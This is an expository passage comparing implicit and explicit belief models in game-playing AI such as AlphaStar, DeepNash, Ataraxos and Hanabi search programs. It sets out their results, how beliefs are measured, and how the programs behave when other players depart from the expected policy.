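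The strongest programs for real-time strategy games choose their actions directly from what they have observed, without building an explicit belief about the hidden state. Examples include DeepMind's AlphaStar for StarCraft II and Straka and colleagues' program for Generals.io.

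## Can a program play well without an explicit belief?

AlphaStar and the Generals.io program each choose actions with a *policy network*. The network receives everything the player has observed so far, or features computed from it, and outputs a probability for each possible action. No part of that output describes the hidden state. If the network has learned something like a belief, the belief is *implicit*, meaning it exists only in the numbers passed between the network's layers.

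In principle, such a network can play perfectly, because an equilibrium policy only has to give action probabilities for each information set. In the king-or-jack example, a player with a queen should call a bet if the chance of a king is below 75%. Suppose a network plays thousands of hands against an opponent who bets with half of their jacks. Calling wins more chips than folding, so training raises the probability of calling, and the network never has to calculate that the chance of a king is two thirds.

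A network that receives the whole history has all the evidence that Bayes' rule would use. If it receives only a summary, some of that evidence may be missing.

### Why a policy network cannot supply states for rollouts

Calling with the queen is right whether the chance that the opponent holds a king is 10% or 70%, so nobody can work out the player's belief from the call. A rollout, or simulated game, needs more than a belief about one piece or card. When a Captain attacks a hidden piece in a Stratego rollout, the simulator must have a type for that piece to decide the result.

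Many policy networks also output a *value*, an estimate of how likely the player is to win. But the program can't compare two moves by the values of the positions they lead to without knowing what it would observe after each move, and that depends on the hidden pieces.

Researchers could train a second network to predict the hidden state from the game-playing network's internal activity, but that second network would be an explicit belief model, like the separate network Ataraxos uses for its search.

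### DeepNash

DeepNash, the Stratego program that DeepMind presented in 2022, learned by playing against itself and chose its moves without search. To stop the two sides' policies from cycling as each adapted to the other, Perolat and colleagues penalised each side for moving away from a reference policy. Once training settled, they made the resulting policy the new reference and repeated the process. They called this method Regularised Nash Dynamics.

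DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against the best Stratego programs. In April 2022, it also won 42 of 50 counted games (84%) against expert human players on the Gravon games website, which placed it in the site's all-time top three.

Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon games are weak evidence of how DeepNash compared with the best humans. Most players had left the site by then, and its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know they were playing a program or taking part in an evaluation, so they had no special reason to try their hardest or to look for a weakness they could exploit again in the next game.

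DeepNash later played visitors to the 2023 world championship, winning 19 games and losing 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Pim Niemeijer. An equilibrium policy would at least break even against anyone over many games, so these losses suggest that DeepNash was still some way from equilibrium, although 28 games are weak evidence. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, so they have a stake in the comparison, but the championship results support their criticism. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

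The weakness may have come from DeepNash's training rather than its lack of an explicit belief. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training used about 5.5 billion games and would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. The networks that arrange and move Ataraxos's pieces learned from about 160 million games at roughly 1/500 of the cost.

### AlphaStar's memory and training

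*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar deals with units it can no longer see. At each step, the network receives a list of the units in view. An LSTM, the type of recurrent network that also reads observations in the Hanabi belief model, combines this list with a memory of earlier steps. Training determines what the memory keeps. It could record where an enemy army disappeared, but no part of the program requires it to.

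AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players by training on 971,000 recorded games. It then improved by playing in a league of current and past versions of itself, along with programs trained to find its weaknesses. The league had 12 learning programs, each trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days.

AlphaStar used the opponent's hidden information only in training, when it compared the results of its actions with a value estimate based on both players' observations. The policy network received only AlphaStar's own observations. Since AlphaStar does not need the value estimate to choose actions, it could play real games without the opponent's observations.

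Suppose a hidden enemy army is equally likely to be large or small, and you win 20% of games against the large army and 80% against the small one. Based on your own observations, your chance of winning is 50%. If you beat the small army, the result is 50 percentage points better than expected, and training credits your actions with the whole difference. An estimate that includes the opponent's observations would start at 80%, so the win would be only 20 points better than expected, and your actions would get less credit for the luck of meeting a small army. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average squared difference between the result and the estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

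Including the opponent's observations in the value estimate greatly raised AlphaStar's win rate. Vinyals and colleagues tested this on a single map with one pairing of races, training programs against a fixed set of opponents. The programs won 82% of their games on average with those observations and 22% without them.

The finished program played anonymously on the game's official matchmaking system and won 61 of its last 90 games. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the three races. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not show how well it would have done against a person who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

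### What the Generals.io program receives

Straka and colleagues chose which past observations their program keeps and adds to its view of the current turn, instead of giving it a recurrent memory. The main input is 38 grids, each with one number per square of the board.

| Grids | Contents |
|---|---|
| 4 | Armies now in view: all of them, the player's, the opponent's and neutral ones |
| 5 | Squares the player has ever seen, places near past enemy sightings, and every general, castle and mountain found so far |
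| 5 | Who owns each visible square, which squares are hidden, and which hidden squares contain an obstacle or building |
| 6 | The turn number, the point in the 50-turn cycle of reinforcements, and both players' total land and army |
| 2 | The size of the enemy army last seen on each square, and how long ago that was |
| 2 | The square's coordinates |
| 14 | Changes in the size of both players' visible armies over the last seven turns |

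If an enemy army of 40 went out of view 20 turns ago, the network still receives the number 40 at the square where it was last seen, along with a number representing the 20 turns. The program does not move the army to a more likely position or assign it a probability. The network has to learn from experience what an old sighting implies. If a second army is later seen on the same square, its size replaces the first one's.

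The network also receives the opponent's total army and land from the public scoreboard for each of the last 512 turns, a little over four minutes of play. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 army units, so a sudden drop in the opponent's army can reveal a capture that the program could not see.

The program divides the board into 64 blocks of three by three squares. A seven-layer transformer with 15 million parameters combines these blocks with the scoreboard histories. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning, but no prediction of where the opponent's base or armies are.

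### Training by plain self-play

Both players in every training game used the current version of the network. The winner received 1 and the loser −1, with no rewards for intermediate goals such as gaining land. Straka and colleagues used no human games and no league of past opponents.

They trained the network with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. For each move, the program estimates an *advantage* *A*, which is how much better or worse the game went than the value estimate had predicted. It then adjusts the network to increase the average of

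min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*),

where *ρ* is the move's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits *ρ* to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 20% and the move turned out well. The formula rewards raising this to 24%, where *ρ* is 1.2, but gives no further reward for going higher. The limit keeps one batch of lucky games from changing the policy too much. A small bonus for randomness also stops the network from settling on a narrow set of strategies too early.

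An untrained network that moves at random will almost never find and capture a distant base, so the first training games placed the two bases only two to six steps apart. Each time the network could beat a random player in at least 60% of test games, the distance increased, eventually reaching the 17 or more steps of the real game.

Straka and colleagues trained the network only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, which roughly halved the computation in each round. For real games, they used a running average of the network's parameters, which played better than the latest version. Training took seven days on four H200 graphics processors.

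### Two months on the public ladder

The program then played on the public Generals.io ladder for two months without further training. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period, though Straka and colleagues point out that the standings form one continuous record, not ten independent tests. The program won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, including 110 of 158 against people rated 100 or more.

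The program played the two highest-rated humans, winning 189 games and losing 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and winning 32 and losing 18 against shimatetsu. These totals include 15 games played after the two months. The program's lead over Mithraaaa is far too large to be luck, and Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to look for a weakness in a policy that never changed. The evidence that the program is better than shimatetsu is weaker, since a program equal to shimatetsu would do at least this well about 3% of the time.

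The program easily beat two earlier bots. One was zero v3, a program from *Artificial Generals Intelligence* that was trained partly on human games. The new program won 22 of 23 games against zero v3 and lost the other because of a connection failure.

The other bot, Human.exe, follows hand-written rules and does keep an explicit belief. When an army disappears from view, it tracks several possible routes the army could have taken, and it uses changes in the scoreboard to estimate where the opponent's base is. It lost all 13 of its games. The two programs also differed in almost every other way, so this does not show that keeping a belief was a handicap.

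### Traces of a belief inside the network

Straka and colleagues looked for signs that the network had learned to estimate where the enemy base was. They examined its 56 *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine how much weight to give each piece of the input. For one head, they compared the block that received the most weight in the value calculation to the block that contained the enemy base, over 1.5 million turns of self-play.

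| Stage of the game | Correct block | Correct or neighbouring block |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, base still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| Base revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

Before contact, the head did no better than a player who ruled out half of the blocks and guessed among the rest. The rules alone let a player rule out much of that half, because the bases must be at least 17 steps apart. After contact, the head was right 20 times as often as a random guess.

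In one game, the head's attention narrowed to about a third of the map when the players first met on turn 44. By turn 55, it was concentrated around one block, although the program had seen nothing more of the enemy. Straka and colleagues suggest that the lack of an attack may have been evidence against the nearer locations, since an opponent based there could already have arrived.

The pattern looks like a belief about the location of the base, but attention weights are not probabilities, and the network may not use this head to choose moves. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the head's attention and checking whether the moves change. Even if the moves change, the head covers only the location of the base, and a rollout would also need the opponent's land and the size of every hidden army.

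### Barrage Stratego with and without search

The most direct comparison comes from Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight pieces instead of 40. Sokota and colleagues arranged matches against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion. The belief network was still training when the matches began, so the move network had to play without search. It beat all three. Once the belief network was ready, the full program played a second series against the world number one, who had lost to the move network by the smallest margin.

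| Opponent | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, world number four | No | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot, world number three | No | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer, world number one | No | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer, world number one | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

The three series without search total 91 wins and 50 losses, which is strong evidence that a program can beat top players without an explicit belief. But the 26–21 result against Niemeijer is too close to show that the move network was better than him.

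The score against Niemeijer was 12 percentage points higher with search. If search made no difference and the games were independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five. But the order of the series probably hid part of the gain. Niemeijer faced the program with search second, after 50 games against a program that arranged its pieces in the same way and moved them in a similar style, so he knew more about his opponent by then.

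Results from other games also suggest that search helps. In full Stratego, search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. A 123-point lead normally corresponds to a score of about 67%, though Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo ratings can be misleading in Stratego.

In dou dizhu, the policy network without search beat PerfectDou, the best previous program, by an average of 0.152 points per deal. Adding search raised the margin to 0.199 points. The version with search also beat the policy network alone by 0.107 points.

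### The costs and benefits of an explicit belief

A program without an explicit belief is simpler to build. The Generals.io program has one network and one training process. Ataraxos also needs a belief network and a simulator that it can start from any guessed position.

Speed matters most in real-time games. Generals.io allows half a second per turn, and Straka and colleagues' network typically took 32 milliseconds on a laptop without a graphics processor. In Stratego, Ataraxos's move network takes about 4 milliseconds on an H100, and the full search takes about 300 times as long.

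A separate belief model can also make mistakes that spoil the search. If it rarely generates the true state, even accurate rollouts will evaluate moves for the wrong positions. For example, poor beliefs hurt Hu and colleagues' Hanabi program. Vinyals and colleagues say that leaving search out of AlphaStar avoids the difficulties caused by imperfect models.

However, an implicit belief still depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays. A network trained by self-play learns what a move usually indicates about the hidden information when its own policy makes that move. This can be as wrong for a human opponent as an explicit belief trained on the same games, and the error is harder to detect.

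An explicit belief is much easier to inspect. A researcher can use Ataraxos's belief network to estimate how likely a certain piece is to be the Marshal, then compare the estimates with the truth over many games. Straka and colleagues found one head that they could interpret, but most of the others had no clear meaning. Many also seemed to change function when the game changed, such as when the players first met.

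The other main advantage of an explicit belief is search. Given the same observations, a policy network produces the same move probabilities however much time is available. A program that can generate possible hidden states can use extra time to test its options and correct some of the network's mistakes.

Straka and colleagues did not test a version of their program with search. Their simulator can play more than 40 million turns per second on one H200. But the program would need a way to generate the opponent's base, land and armies before it could use the simulator for rollouts during a real game, and it would have to finish within half a second.

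## How good are approximate beliefs, and how is that measured?

Researchers can score a belief against the true hidden states in recorded games, or measure how well a program plays when it uses that belief. The two kinds of test can give different results, since a program may play well with a poor belief or gain little from a good one.

### Comparing a belief with the truth

Researchers use cross-entropy to score belief networks on new games as well as to train them. Even an exact belief usually scores above zero, such as the 0.56 in the king-or-jack example. When a network that is 95% sure of the king scores 0.79, only the extra 0.23 is an error. In general,

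cross-entropy = entropy of the exact belief + KL(exact belief, learned belief).

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the exact belief. The second is the network's error, which is zero only when its belief matches the exact one. In Stratego, nobody can compute the exact belief, so a high cross-entropy could mean a poor network or a position with little evidence. The score also weights all hidden pieces equally. Confusing a Sergeant with a Lieutenant can raise the score as much as an equally large error about the Flag, even though capturing the Flag wins the game.

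Another test is *calibration*, which means that things given a 70% probability turn out to be true 70% of the time. To check this, a researcher collects all predictions close to 70% from many games and counts how many were right. Overconfident beliefs fail this test, but a belief can pass it and still be vague. Before the first move in Stratego, a program could give each of the opponent's 40 pieces a 2.5% chance of being the Flag. One in 40 is the Flag, so these predictions are perfectly calibrated, even if the opponent always puts it in the same corner.

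Checking the calibration of each piece separately also misses impossible combinations. For instance, the separate 50% predictions for the Flag and the Bomb on two squares are perfectly calibrated, even though sampling each square independently can put the Flag on both. Hu and colleagues report no calibration test for their Hanabi network, and Sokota and colleagues report none for Ataraxos.

### How often a sampler picks the true deal

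A program that searches from samples has a more specific need: the true state should come up often. Solinas, Rebstock and Buro (2019), in *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games*, measured this for skat with the *true state sampling ratio*,

ratio = P(true state) ÷ (1/*n*) = *n* × P(true state),

where *n* is the number of states still possible. If 1,000 deals are possible and the belief gives the true one a probability of 2%, the program picks it 20 times as often as it would by uniform guessing. A belief that was certain of the truth would score 1,000. Once only ten deals remain, certainty scores just ten, so the ratio can fall during a game while the belief improves.

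Averages of this ratio can mislead. Suppose a belief gives the true deal a probability of 10% in one position and 0.001% in another, and each position has 1,000 possible deals. The ratios are 100 and 0.01, which average about 50, but the average cross-entropy is 6.9, the same as for uniform guessing. An overconfident belief can also have a higher average ratio than the correct one. In the king-or-jack example, the correct belief averages 1.25 after a bet, while a belief that is always certain of the king averages 1.5.

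The skat network estimates, for each of the 32 cards, the probability that it started in each player's hand or among the two face-down cards. It learned from 20 million games between people. The program then lists every legal deal and, for each one, multiplies the probabilities of its card locations.

Solinas and colleagues compared this network with two methods that used only the bidding and the choice of game. One was a similar network, and the other used the tables from Kermit, an earlier program that played about as well as human experts. The network that also used the cards played so far had the highest ratio in nearly every situation, with the clearest lead in the middle of the game.

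They then gave each belief to the same determinization search, PIMC, with 320 sampled deals per move. The table shows how many more points per game each version scored than an opponent that sampled deals uniformly, in 2,500 matches of two games each. In suit games, one player chooses a trump suit and plays against the other two. In grand games only the jacks are trumps, and in null games the lone player tries to lose every trick.

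| Belief | Suit | Grand | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, bidding only | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Kermit's tables, bidding only | 4.6 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Network, bidding and play | 8.3 | 4.0 | 10.8 |

Beliefs clearly matter in skat, but less in grand games, where the best network's lead over Kermit was not statistically significant. The lone player won about 92% of grand games whichever program was playing. Solinas and colleagues took the test deals from games in which people had bid, and suggest that people choose grand only when they are almost sure to win. A better belief rarely changes the result of such a deal.

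### Measuring the play instead

Exploitability can reveal a weakness that ordinary opponents never find. But it measures the whole program, so a researcher who wants to isolate the belief's effect must change only the belief and measure again.

Calculating a program's exploitability exactly is practical only in fairly small games. In larger games, researchers can train an opponent to beat the program, as Sokota, Farina and colleagues did in three-by-three Dark Hex. The trained opponent may miss the best attack, so its winnings give only a lower limit on exploitability. Sokota and colleagues report no exploitability figure for Ataraxos in Stratego.

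Playing strength, measured by scores, win rates or Elo ratings, is what most designers ultimately want to improve. But it depends on the search, the evaluation and the opponents as well as the beliefs, and it has little room to rise when a program is already close to perfect. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports that four search methods scored between 24.57 and 24.62 in Hanabi, where the maximum is 25. These scores were too close to separate the methods. With two hint tokens instead of eight, the scores were further apart, ranging from 23.60 to 23.76.

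### How SPARTA computes an exact belief

In two-player Hanabi, a program can compute the exact belief and compare a learned belief with it. Facebook AI (2019) said the hardest part of adding search to Hanabi was finding the right probabilities for a player's own cards. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes SPARTA, the method used to add search. In its simplest version, one player searches and the partner always follows a blueprint strategy that both know.

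Suppose you are the player who searches. SPARTA tracks your possible hands as follows.

1. It lists every hand you could hold and weights each by the number of ways to deal it from the cards you cannot see.
2. When your partner acts, it works out what the blueprint would have done for each hand on the list, and deletes the hands that would have led to a different action.
3. If the action was a hint, it deletes the hands that contradict the hint.
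4. When you see another card, it lowers the number of unseen copies and corrects the weights.

The second step is possible because you know everything your partner used to choose the action except your own hand, and the list supplies that. As a formula, the update is

new weight ∝ old weight × P(partner's action | hand) × P(what you then observe | hand, action).

The blueprint always chooses the same action in the same situation, so the middle factor is either 1 or 0.

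For example, suppose you know that your newest card is white and you have seen no white cards. The deck has three white 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5, so the card has a 30% chance of being a 1. Your partner then hints about a different card. If a partner following the blueprint would give that hint only when your white card was a 1 or a 2, five of the ten copies remain possible, and the probability of a 1 rises to 60%.

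To choose an action, SPARTA draws hands from this belief, tries each action and simulates the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint. It departs from the blueprint only if another action scores at least 0.05 points more on average. Lerer and colleagues prove that this cannot lower the expected score by more than

2*T*Δ|*A*| ÷ √*N*,

where *T* is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |*A*| the number of actions and *N* the number of rollouts per decision. The proof relies on an exact belief. It is also a statement about very large numbers of rollouts: with 40 turns, 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 rollouts, the permitted loss is 400 points. In practice, search improved every blueprint they tested.

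Keeping the belief exact takes about two million evaluations of the blueprint per game, the same number needed to play 40,000 ordinary games. The list of possible hands can start with nearly ten million entries, but hints and the partner's actions usually make it much shorter.

### Search with exact and learned beliefs

Hu and colleagues ran SPARTA and Learned Belief Search, their program that draws hands from an autoregressive network, on the same blueprints. Each score below is an average over 5,000 two-player games, with the time per game in brackets.

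| Cards per player | No search | Exact belief | Learned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 (under 1 s) | 24.52 (215 s) | 24.48 (47 s) |
| 6 | 24.57 (under 1 s) | 24.82 (1,747 s) | 24.76 (42 s) |
| 7 | 23.67 (under 1 s) | Out of memory | 24.26 (58 s) |

The learned belief kept 91% of the gain from exact search with five-card hands and 76% with six-card hands. Both shortfalls are small but real, since the standard errors are about 0.01. Exact search needs so much memory because it stores the state of the policy's recurrent network for every possible hand. Scores in different rows are not comparable because a hint gives a player more information when the hand is larger, and because Hu and colleagues halved the supply of hint tokens in the seven-card game to keep it difficult.

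The two programs also differed in how far they looked ahead. SPARTA simulated every game to the end, while Learned Belief Search stopped after 16 moves and used the blueprint's estimate of the remaining score. When Learned Belief Search also played to the end, it scored 24.42 with five cards and kept only 77% of the gain. This comparison better isolates the effect of the learned belief, which lowered the score by about 0.10 points rather than 0.04. Stopping early recovered some of the loss, perhaps because it kept the search away from positions that were rare in training.

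The gap between exact and learned search stayed modest when Hu and colleagues changed the blueprint and trained a new belief network for each one. A blueprint trained for only one hour scored 15.38 by itself, 19.53 with exact search and 19.27 with learned search. The strongest blueprint scored 24.42 by itself, 24.66 with exact search and 24.62 with learned search. A faster search that looked just one move ahead took six seconds per game and still raised a blueprint's score from 24.08 to 24.26.

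### The gap between the beliefs themselves

Hu and colleagues also compared beliefs directly over 1,000 games by plotting the cross-entropy per card at each turn for the exact belief, the learned belief and a hints-only belief. The hints-only belief used card counts and the literal content of hints, but no inferences from the partner's choices. The learned belief was considerably better than the hints-only one throughout but worse than the exact belief, with the largest gap late in the game.

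The gap between the exact belief and the network may be larger than the curves show. The exact belief predicted each card separately, while the network received the true values of the earlier cards in the hand before it predicted the next. Given the same information, the exact belief would do at least as well as its curve shows.

Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, tried to reduce such errors by training the belief network further during play. At each decision, their program draws possible states from its previous belief, simulates one step from each and trains the network for another 10,000 steps on the results, so that it can specialize in situations close to the current one. The table gives the cross-entropy from one player's point of view over 300 games. The last column converts each score into a typical probability (the geometric mean)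 for the true card.

| Belief | Cross-entropy per card | Typical probability of the true card |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and hints only | 1.73 | 18% |
| Learned | 1.52 | 22% |
| Learned, with extra training during play | 1.39 | 25% |

For comparison, the cross-entropy for a card from a full deck, before any evidence, is 3.17, or a probability of about 4%. Most of the drop comes from the rules and hints, and a smaller part comes from the network's inferences from the partner's behaviour. Sokota, Hu and colleagues also found that search with the fine-tuned belief could compete with search with an exact one.

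### Current Hanabi scores

The Ataraxos scores below are averages over 10,000 games per setting. The 2020 column shows SPARTA with one player searching from an exact belief.

| Players | SPARTA, 2020 | Ataraxos, no search | Ataraxos, one player searches | Ataraxos, all search | Perfect games when all search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.53 | 24.45 | 24.61 | 24.65 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.61 | 24.78 | 24.86 | 89.9% |
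| 4 | 24.49 | 24.47 | 24.68 | 24.85 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 23.91 | 23.49 | 24.01 | 24.41 | 58.1% |

Ataraxos and SPARTA started from different blueprint policies, so the table does not show how their beliefs compare. Scores rose with each additional player who searched, even though the belief network had trained on games without search.

Sokota and colleagues' claim that all four results are a new state of the art is doubtful for two players. They compare their 24.65 with the 24.62 of Fickinger and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues had already reached 24.66, an effectively equal score, with exact search on their strongest blueprint. For four and five players, Lerer and colleagues mention hand-written programs that score close to 25 by using hints as a numerical code, so the record there applies only to programs that learn their own policies.

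### Stratego with a uniform belief

For Stratego there is no exact belief to compare the learned one with, but Sokota and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the learned belief with a uniform one, which assumes that the opponent arranged and moved the pieces at random.

| Belief used in search | Rollouts per move | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
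| Uniform | 1,000 | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Learned | 1,000 | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Learned | 200 | 2189 | 2164–2216 |

Search gained a measured 123 points with the learned belief and 53 with the uniform belief, or 43% as much. The 70-point difference would normally correspond to a score of about 60% for the learned-belief version against the uniform-belief version.

The confidence intervals for the two beliefs overlap between 2177 and 2188, but this does not rule out a real difference. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 130 points, so the learned belief probably helps. But the 43% share is very uncertain, and the same figures are consistent with anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

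Other parts of the search mattered more than the belief. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the network's policy, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the version with no search. They explain that the search then exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. Zhang and Sandholm found that a weaker evaluation reduced Obscuro's performance far more than giving all of the opponent's information sets equal weight.

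### Why a better belief may add little strength

One possible reason is that search averages over many samples, so a few bad guesses have little influence. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this in Phantom Go, where MAPLE won 72.2% of its games when it searched from one guessed board per move and 83.7% when it used five. In skat, however, uniform sampling did not catch up with the best network as the number of samples grew. The network led by 9.4 points in suit games and 8.9 in null games with 80 deals per move, and by 8.3 and 10.8 with 320. Averaging over more samples reduces random error but does not correct errors in the belief that the samples are drawn from.

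A second reason is that many errors affect all candidate moves equally. Ataraxos tests every move on the same guessed arrangements, so if those guesses make the opponent look weaker than it is, every move may seem 0.05 better than it should. The policy update then multiplies the weight of every move by e^(0.05/0.022), or about 9.7. This factor cancels when the program rescales the weights to add up to one, so the error has no effect.

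An error in a program's beliefs matters only if it changes which move the program chooses. Suppose that attacking a hidden piece with your Captain gains 0.1 if the piece is weaker and loses 0.2 if it is stronger, compared with the best alternative. Attacking is then right if the chance that the piece is stronger is below one third. A program that estimates this chance at 21% when it is really 5% still picks the right move. But if the piece has just chased your Captain and the chance is really 73%, a program that still estimates 21% will attack and usually lose the Captain. Sokota and colleagues did not measure how often a better belief changes the choice of move, so this explanation remains untested.

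The third possibility is that the move network already extracts much of the information that the belief network would provide. Both networks receive the same input, including the record of threats and retreats, so training should reward the move network for learning what such behaviour usually means.

The rollouts rely heavily on this knowledge. After 40 moves it is Ataraxos's turn again, so the network evaluates the position without using the guessed types of pieces that are still hidden. A wrong guess about a piece in a far corner can therefore affect the result only through the simulated opponent's moves. The final policy also stays close to the network's own policy, which reflects the same knowledge.

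Sokota and colleagues did not test this explanation either, but results from other games fit it. The skat program and MAPLE both evaluate guessed states with the hidden information filled in, so they depend more on good guesses. The trained choice of boards raised MAPLE's rating by 145 Elo points in Phantom Go and 190 in Dark Hex. This is weak support, since the games and programs differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also trained each version of MAPLE with its own way of choosing boards, so part of the gain may come from better training games.

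Hanabi could provide a closer comparison, because its simulated players also receive only what they could observe. But Hu and colleagues did not run a search with the hints-only belief, the nearest equivalent to the uniform belief in Stratego. In Stratego, researchers could remove the history from the move network's input, retrain the network and compare the uniform and learned beliefs again. If the network has been using the history to infer the hidden pieces, the learned belief should then add more than 70 points.

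## What happens when the other players do not act as the belief assumes?

A belief learned from self-play can be wrong when the other player is a human, another program or a teammate who searches during play, because each may make the same move for a different reason than the players in self-play did.

In the king-or-jack example, you assume the opponent always bets with a king, so if they pass, you conclude that they have a jack. A real opponent might pass with a king to set a trap. Your belief would then give the true card a probability of zero, even though you applied Bayes' rule correctly. If the assumed policy bet with every king and every jack, a pass would have zero probability with either card, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

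A complete list of hands has the same weakness. In the earlier Hanabi example, SPARTA assumes that your partner follows the blueprint, so it concludes from a hint that your white card is a 1 or a 2. A partner with other habits might give the same hint when the card is a 5, and SPARTA would then remove your real hand from its list. Obscuro can't lose the true chess position this way, because it removes positions only when the rules and its observations exclude them.

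### When both Hanabi players search

The problem can arise even between copies of the same program. In Learned Belief Search, the belief network trains on games in which both players follow the blueprint. Its inferences from your partner's moves are correct when only you search, because your partner still follows the blueprint, but if your partner searches too, some of their moves depart from it and the network's inferences from those moves are wrong.

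Hu and colleagues tested this in two-player Hanabi. The blueprint alone scored 24.08. The score rose to 24.48 when one player searched, but only to 24.34 when both did, so adding a second searcher removed about a third of the gain.

Search by both players does not lower the score when the belief accounts for it. In tests by Sokota, Hu and colleagues, SPARTA started from a blueprint that scored 24.23 and reached 24.57 with one player searching and 24.61 with both. This suggests that the loss in Learned Belief Search came from the outdated belief.

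Ataraxos's Hanabi scores rose with every player who searched, although its belief network also trained on games without search. In the five-player game, the score was 24.01 with one player searching, 24.21 with two, 24.34 with three, 24.39 with four and 24.41 with all five. In dou dizhu, where two peasants play as a team against the landlord, the peasants' result improved by 0.12 points per deal when both searched.

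The more important reason for the different results may be how far each search can depart from the blueprint. Learned Belief Search switches to the action with the best average as soon as it leads the blueprint's choice by 0.05 points. In Ataraxos, with its Hanabi step size of 30 and values measured in points, the same lead multiplies an action's relative weight by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If the network gave that action a probability of 1% and the blueprint's usual choice 99%, the update would raise the 1% to only about 4%, so the search would rarely mislead a partner who still assumes the blueprint. The networks probably do not explain the different results, because Sokota and colleagues used Hu and colleagues' network designs and belief-training method. Both searches also ran about 10,000 rollouts per decision.

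Sokota, Farina and colleagues give this reason for penalising changes of policy. Their mirror descent search, adapted from Hu and colleagues' program, uses such a penalty. The search reached its score of 24.62 when both players used it with a learned belief.

These results make the penalty the most likely explanation, but none of the papers isolates its effect in Hanabi. The blueprints came from different training methods, and Ataraxos simulated every game to the end, while the main version of Learned Belief Search stopped after 16 moves. Researchers could test this explanation by running Ataraxos with both players searching, once with the penalty and once without it.

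### Rebuilding the belief during play

A program can also change the belief to fit the new policy, instead of keeping the policy close to the old belief. Sokota, Hu and colleagues do this by giving their belief network extra training during play, which they call *belief fine-tuning*. It happens in four steps after each move.

1. Draw possible hidden states from the belief for the previous turn.
2. In each state, simulate one move with the policy now in use, including any changes that the search made.
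3. Work out what the players would observe after each simulated move.
4. Train the belief network on these pairs of observations and hidden states.

The program then gives the network the real observation, and the network outputs the new belief. On the next turn, the program draws its samples from that belief and trains the original network again.

In the king-or-jack example, the original network learned from an opponent who bluffed with one jack in three, so after a bet it gives the king a probability of 75%. Suppose a search changes the policy to bet with every jack. The program draws 1,000 cards from the belief before the bet, about 500 of each, and simulates the new policy with each one. All 1,000 simulated opponents bet, so the network learns from these examples to give the king a probability of 50%.

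Belief fine-tuning can also approximate a public belief state, the starting point of ReBeL's search. This belief depends on every policy the players have used so far. A network that learned it in the usual way would need those policies as input, and each policy may be a network with millions of parameters. Sokota, Hu and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to do this. Belief fine-tuning doesn't need the policies as input, because the search fixes the latest policy before training starts, so the training examples reflect it, and the belief that supplied the samples already reflects the earlier ones.

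Fine-tuning lowered the cross-entropy per card by 0.09 when neither player searched, 0.13 when one did and 0.19 when both did. The 0.09 gain cannot come from a change of policy, so it probably comes from specialising in nearby situations. The gains were larger with search, as expected if search makes the original belief less accurate.

The same pattern appears in the scores. In the table below, both players search with RLSearch, the method that retrains its policy during play.

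| Cards per player and hint tokens | No search | Learned belief | Fine-tuned belief | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards, 8 hints | 24.23 | 24.35 | 24.58 | 24.62 |
| 5 cards, 2 hints | 22.99 | 23.35 | 23.69 | 23.76 |
| 7 cards, 4 hints | 23.67 | 23.71 | 24.18 | Too large to compute |

In the five-card games, the fine-tuned belief kept about 90% of the gain from exact search, while the original network kept 31% with eight hints and 47% with two. Sokota, Hu and colleagues found one reason for the difference by comparing how much improvement over the blueprint each search predicted. Search with the original belief greatly overestimated its improvement throughout the game, while estimates with the fine-tuned belief were close to those from an exact belief until near the end.

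The seven-card result was the first success for approximate public-belief search in a game too large for an exact belief. But a single searcher with a fine-tuned belief also scored 24.18, so adding a second searcher made no measurable difference. Mirror descent search, which relies on the penalty and leaves the belief unchanged, did slightly better in the same game.

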